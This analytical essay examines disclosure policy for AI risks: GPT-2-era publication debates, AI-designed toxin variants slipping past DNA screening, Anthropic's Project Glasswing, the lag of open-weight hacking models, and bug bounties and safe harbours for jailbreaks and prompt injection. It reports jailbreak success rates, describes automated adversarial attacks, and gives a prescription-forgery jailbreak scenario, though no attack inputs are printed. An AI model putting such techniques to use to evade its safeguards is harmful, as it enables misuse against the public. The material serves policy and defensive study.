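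Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI resembled the harder cases, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. They gave the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People can hardly stop recognising one another by voice, and software that detects fake voices might have to monitor everybody's calls. Detectors also help attackers. When Grover's developers used one to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to catch. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, so they have the least to learn from a published paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

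They gave little weight to the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They wrote that a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This advice is reasonable for a field that can agree on a rule, but a laboratory acting alone may put itself at a disadvantage by keeping its work secret while its competitors publish.

### What secrecy costs

Those costs include less outside scrutiny as well as slower research. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves noted that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing and hold them to account. In a staged release, the developer chooses who may examine the model, and auditors may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the auditors.

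Withholding a model also concentrates power in its developer, which can still use the model for its own work and decide which other companies may use it, including its customers' competitors. Such control is worth much more over a model that finds flaws in everybody's software than it was over GPT-2. Open weights avoid this concentration. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that users can run open-weight models privately, that no provider can withdraw them, and that some safety research requires them.

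On the other hand, the institute points out that nobody can recall open weights once they are released, and that users can remove the model's safeguards. A developer who withholds a model that turns out to be harmless can still release it later. This difference favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, provided that the wait is temporary and somebody uses the time.

### A private repair to DNA screening

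One case in biology nearly met the conditions that make coordinated disclosure work in software. Companies that make custom DNA use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to generate altered versions of the genetic code for a known toxin. They sent these to four DNA companies, and nearly all the altered versions passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

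Microsoft's researchers instead worked privately with the screening providers. They tested more than 75,000 altered proteins against four commercial systems, and thousands got through, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The providers then updated their software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences.

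The improvement is real, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. "Nearly all passed" comes from a small trial with one toxin, while "97 per cent caught" covers only the sequences the team judged most dangerous. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

Biology is one of the fields where Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to favour attackers. In this case, though, the weakness was in software that a few providers could update without any action by the public. The researchers still didn't publish everything after the repair. IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, holds the sensitive data and code, sorts them into tiers by hazard, and vets researchers who apply for access. Software embargoes normally end with the release of full details, but these restrictions have no fixed end. They make the 97 per cent figure harder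 for outsiders to check, but the remaining 3 per cent is a good reason to keep them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find software flaws and build working exploits on its own. The company offered it to selected defenders under a scheme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a head start, and promises up to $100 million in usage credits.

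In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could lead to catastrophe. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The general public still had to wait for access because, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

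Glasswing is closer to coordinated disclosure than GPT-2's release was, because its members could use the time to patch their own software. But Anthropic was sharing a tool for finding flaws, and no single patch protects against such a tool.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the case for caution was good and titled his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) reports a discussion on Reddit in which people compared the announcement with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Anthropic does benefit when people believe its model is powerful, but AISI's own tests showed that Mythos Preview had made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made another such jump in the same month.

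The objection about power came from Z.ai, a Chinese competitor that publishes its models' weights. It argued that a few companies with closed models should not control the tools of cyber defence, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August. Z.ai was then preparing to release GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Yet it too gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

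### How long a capability stays rare

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. By September, its researchers thought GLM-5.3 was the first such model. Z.ai had published its weights in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

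Anthropic has an interest in making open competitors look dangerous, so independent measurements of the lag matter. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the previous model, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry assessed GLM-5.3 using an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

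| Measurement | Open-weight model | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

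AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI is less confident in the result from the simulated networks because it has fewer of them. These networks also had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-guarded company's network.

Barry's figure complicates Anthropic's account, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though no open model had done better in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.3 is therefore probably weaker than Mythos Preview, but it can still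 do damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. One of these attacks needed about $1,000 of computing.

These lags are weak evidence of what restricting access achieved. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to the public, but GLM-5.2 took four months to match it because Anthropic kept the weights private. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview the same way, attackers could have tried to get past its safeguards, though Anthropic could have monitored the service and shut it off. Glasswing removed that risk but probably did little to delay the first open-weight rival.

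How much the delay helped depends on how much defenders fixed in the meantime. Glasswing's members could patch their own products, but most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November. Bostrom had warned in 2011 that if a country can't keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation, developing the next generation sooner may speed up both sides without lengthening its lead. Similarly, an AI company that withholds its strongest model while hurrying to build a stronger one may bring forward the date when everyone has a model as strong as the one it withheld.

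Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the delay mattered much. In early autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of unusual harm. After October's run of serious flaws, including PHP2Shell, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but he admitted to being nervous and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how everyone maintains software. His evidence counts against the direst predictions about GLM-5.3, but it is much weaker evidence about an April release of Mythos Preview, because by the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's members had spent more than four months using a stronger model to find and patch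 their own flaws.

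## Reporting jailbreaks and other model flaws, 2023 to 2026

Developers that sell powerful AI models to the public rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Outsiders constantly test those safeguards, and some find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The finder can report the jailbreak to the developer, publish it or keep it secret. She can also disclose that it exists and how often it works without publishing the input.

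Zou, Wang and colleagues chose something close to full disclosure for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They had found a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, using models whose weights anyone could download. The jailbreaks also worked on commercial models, with success rates of up to 84 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2 and 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude. The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the full method and the code.

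Their reasons for publishing resembled those of Hobbs and Dodd. They argued that the method was simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any determined team would have found it. But in their own tests it succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the best earlier automatic method. Publication therefore gave attackers some help, especially those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could run the code but could not have invented it. It also helped defenders, because a company that tested only its own model could easily have missed that jailbreaks made on one model worked on others.

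### How a model flaw differs from a software flaw

Software vendors can usually remove a flaw completely, but when AI developers block a particular jailbreak, close variants may still work. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that a deeper repair may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Zou and colleagues pointed to a discouraging precedent in image recognition, where hardly anyone used the best defences against similar attacks because they were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. A finder who waited for a complete repair might wait for ever. This favours publishing the general weakness early but holding back the working input until the developer has blocked it. The finder needn't wait long after that to publish the input, because a change to a hosted model reaches every user at once, leaving no patch gap.

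The same jailbreak can also work on several companies' models. Suppose five companies each have an 80 per cent chance of blocking it within 30 days. If they work independently, the chance that all five block it in that time is 33 per cent. This is a reason to publish later and to tell all five at the same time. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process by which developers could warn one another of such risks. But telling more companies increases the risk of a leak, as PHP's maintainers learned.

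A software exploit usually either works or fails, whereas a jailbreak may work one time in twenty. Attackers can still use such a jailbreak, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once 92 per cent of the time. But everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report of one email missed by a spam filter is almost useless to the developer, but a repeatable way of getting past the filter is worth knowing about. A finder therefore has to run an input many times and count the successes before she reports it. She needs more evidence as a result, but this is not a reason to publish earlier or later.

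Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what the developer meant the model to do. Meta documented the purpose and limits of its Llama 2 model in detail, while the French company Mistral released a model for others to build on and wrote much less about it. An answer that breaks the rules for one model may be acceptable from the other. A developer can therefore dismiss a report by saying that the model is working as intended, much as Microsoft denied in 1997 that its password weakness was a security flaw. Once a developer has refused to act, the finder has little reason to delay publication, unless the input is too dangerous to publish at all.

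After a developer releases a model's weights, it can't fix the copies people already have. Those people can also remove the safeguards themselves, so a jailbreak for the model gives attackers little they lacked, and delaying publication protects almost nobody. This favours earlier publication, unless the jailbreak also works on hosted models, as Zou's did.

### Safe harbours and referees

A finder also has to consider what the developer might do to her. The terms of service for the most popular AI systems forbade jailbreaking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers had their accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. American law may also let companies sue people who exceed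 their authorised access to a computer or get round a technical lock on copyrighted material.

The group's evidence about how the rules affected research came from informal conversations with colleagues, which left out anyone the rules had already deterred. Those who continued said they shared findings only with close contacts, or studied milder problems than they would have liked.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith under stated rules. A company would treat such testing as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbade it. It would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and it would offer an open appeals process and reinstate anyone suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed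 period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues answered the concern that criminals could call themselves researchers by proposing that protection depend on what people had done. Anyone who misused a jailbreak would lose that protection. They also suggested that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They did not want a company to be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own rules. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. However, no company can promise immunity from criminal law, and testing whether a model will produce illegal images may be a crime.

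A safe harbour protects the finder but doesn't oblige the developer to accept her report. Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure to address that problem. The developer first publishes a model card, which states what the model is for and which weaknesses the developer doesn't plan to fix. A finder then submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour is in scope. If it rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may see confidential data that the developer won't show her. The developer also keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions, since a repaired flaw can come back.

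A developer could escape much of this by writing a narrow card. Cattell and colleagues would widen the card to include any use that becomes common, even if the developer never intended it. That helps with popular uses, but the panel would still depend on developers agreeing to obey it.

### One report, three companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, called for standard reports, legal protection and a way to relay reports to other companies in the supply chain, according to a summary in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting form on these ideas after surveying 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. Existing forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports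 with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

Suppose a pharmacist finds an input that gets chatbots from companies A, B and C to help forge prescriptions. She tries it 40 times on each. It works 20 times on A's model, ten times on B's and twice on C's. On the FLARE-AI form she answers that the flaw has caused no harm yet, that someone with bad intent could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. (If it did, she would get directions to specialist authorities instead, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.)

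Based on her answers, the form shows her the questions about vulnerabilities. She has to identify the models, classify and describe the flaw, and say what kind of harm it could do. She can add the exact versions, whether she used a website or a programming interface, how to repeat the test, how many attempts succeeded, which company policies the models' answers broke, and when she plans to publish. Only six fields are compulsory, because researchers said long forms would put people off. But developers need the optional details, because a company may offer one model in several versions through several products, and its staff can't easily reproduce a flaw if they know only the model's name.

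She sends the report to all three companies and to CERT, which coordinates flaws that affect several vendors, and keeps it out of the public databases for now. By default FLARE-AI stores no central copy, since one would attract thieves. But FLARE-AI only delivers reports, so she, CERT and the companies still have to agree on a publication date. If B replies that its policy allows such answers, she has no panel to appeal to.

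Three weeks later, A and C tell her they have blocked the input. She tries it 40 more times on each model, and it fails every time. This is convincing evidence that A has blocked it, because an input that used to work half the time would almost never fail 40 times in a row. It is not convincing for C, where the input worked only 5 per cent of the time, because she would still have a 13 per cent chance of seeing 40 straight failures if C had changed nothing. She would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

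Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of the form with researchers who used it to report real flaws they had already found. They had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

### The companies' own rules

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), though Anthropic was beginning to test one by invitation only. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Vendors' policies put jailbreaks in scope only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for attacks that copy a model.

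Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, still excluded jailbreaks in May 2026, though Anthropic asked people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists a bounty for flaws in its classifiers, the separate systems that screen its models' inputs and outputs. In the public bounty's rules, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but they need its written permission before revealing even that a vulnerability exists. They may still report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, "in our sole determination", act in good faith, but makes no promise about their accounts. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of wording two years earlier. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides alternative wording that companies can adopt, which defines good faith and doesn't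 make the company the only judge of it.

The rules set no date by which Anthropic must let a researcher publish, but from January 2027 Anthropic will give other organisations 30 or 45 days to fix the flaws it finds in their software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* does not generally apply to outsiders' reports about Anthropic itself. The company's public bounty is for flaws in its infrastructure and code, which engineers can patch as they would flaws in any other organisation's software. Anthropic could argue that a fixed deadline makes little sense for jailbreaks because they have no complete patch, but that argument would not cover the flaws in the public bounty.

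OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March 2026. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes serious attacks. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 5 per cent of the time, the attacker hijacks about 500 of them. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, except that OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy.

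OpenAI runs a private programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July 2026 it doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single input that gets past the safeguards on every question in a set about biology. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The company pays more for ordinary security flaws, up to $172,000 for exceptional ones, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

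Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025 and asked users to report them through the feedback tools in its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explains part of the reasoning. A risk of abuse often comes with a feature that Google wants to keep, so the company tries to limit misuse at scale instead of removing the feature. This reasoning is reasonable for a single rude answer but less persuasive for a jailbreak that reliably produces dangerous help, because a finder who uses the feedback tools gets no deadline and no way to appeal.

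### Confidentiality clauses

OpenAI has a good case for secrecy about biology. Full disclosure on Bugtraq let administrators protect their machines, but the public can't protect itself from a stranger who uses a jailbreak to get help with a pathogen. The prompts and answers may themselves be hazardous, and a variant may still work after the developer has blocked the original. The agreement also binds only those who choose to sign it. This reasoning doesn't apply to prompt injection, because people who hear of an attack on their AI agent can cut off its access to their email until the developer fixes the flaw.

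The case against a non-disclosure agreement with no end date is that it recreates the open-ended secrecy that led to Bugtraq. A tester who signs gives up the threat of publication that, in Schneier's view, made private reporting work. She may be unable to say that a safeguard failed, or that it stayed broken for months. People deciding whether to trust the model then have only the developer's account. They can't rely on the public catalogue of numbered software vulnerabilities either, because OpenAI leaves jailbreaks out of the entries it contributes.

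Recent evidence from ordinary software suggests that publicity speeds up repairs. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, the firm said all five flaws it had made public had fixes, while many it had reported privately were still waiting for them. The comparison is weak because the firm may have published only flaws that already had fixes.

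The risk in biology comes mainly from the jailbreak prompts that work and the answers they produce. OpenAI could keep those secret indefinitely, or deposit them with a neutral body, as Microsoft's researchers did with their DNA-screening data. It could still let testers publish how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long each one kept working.
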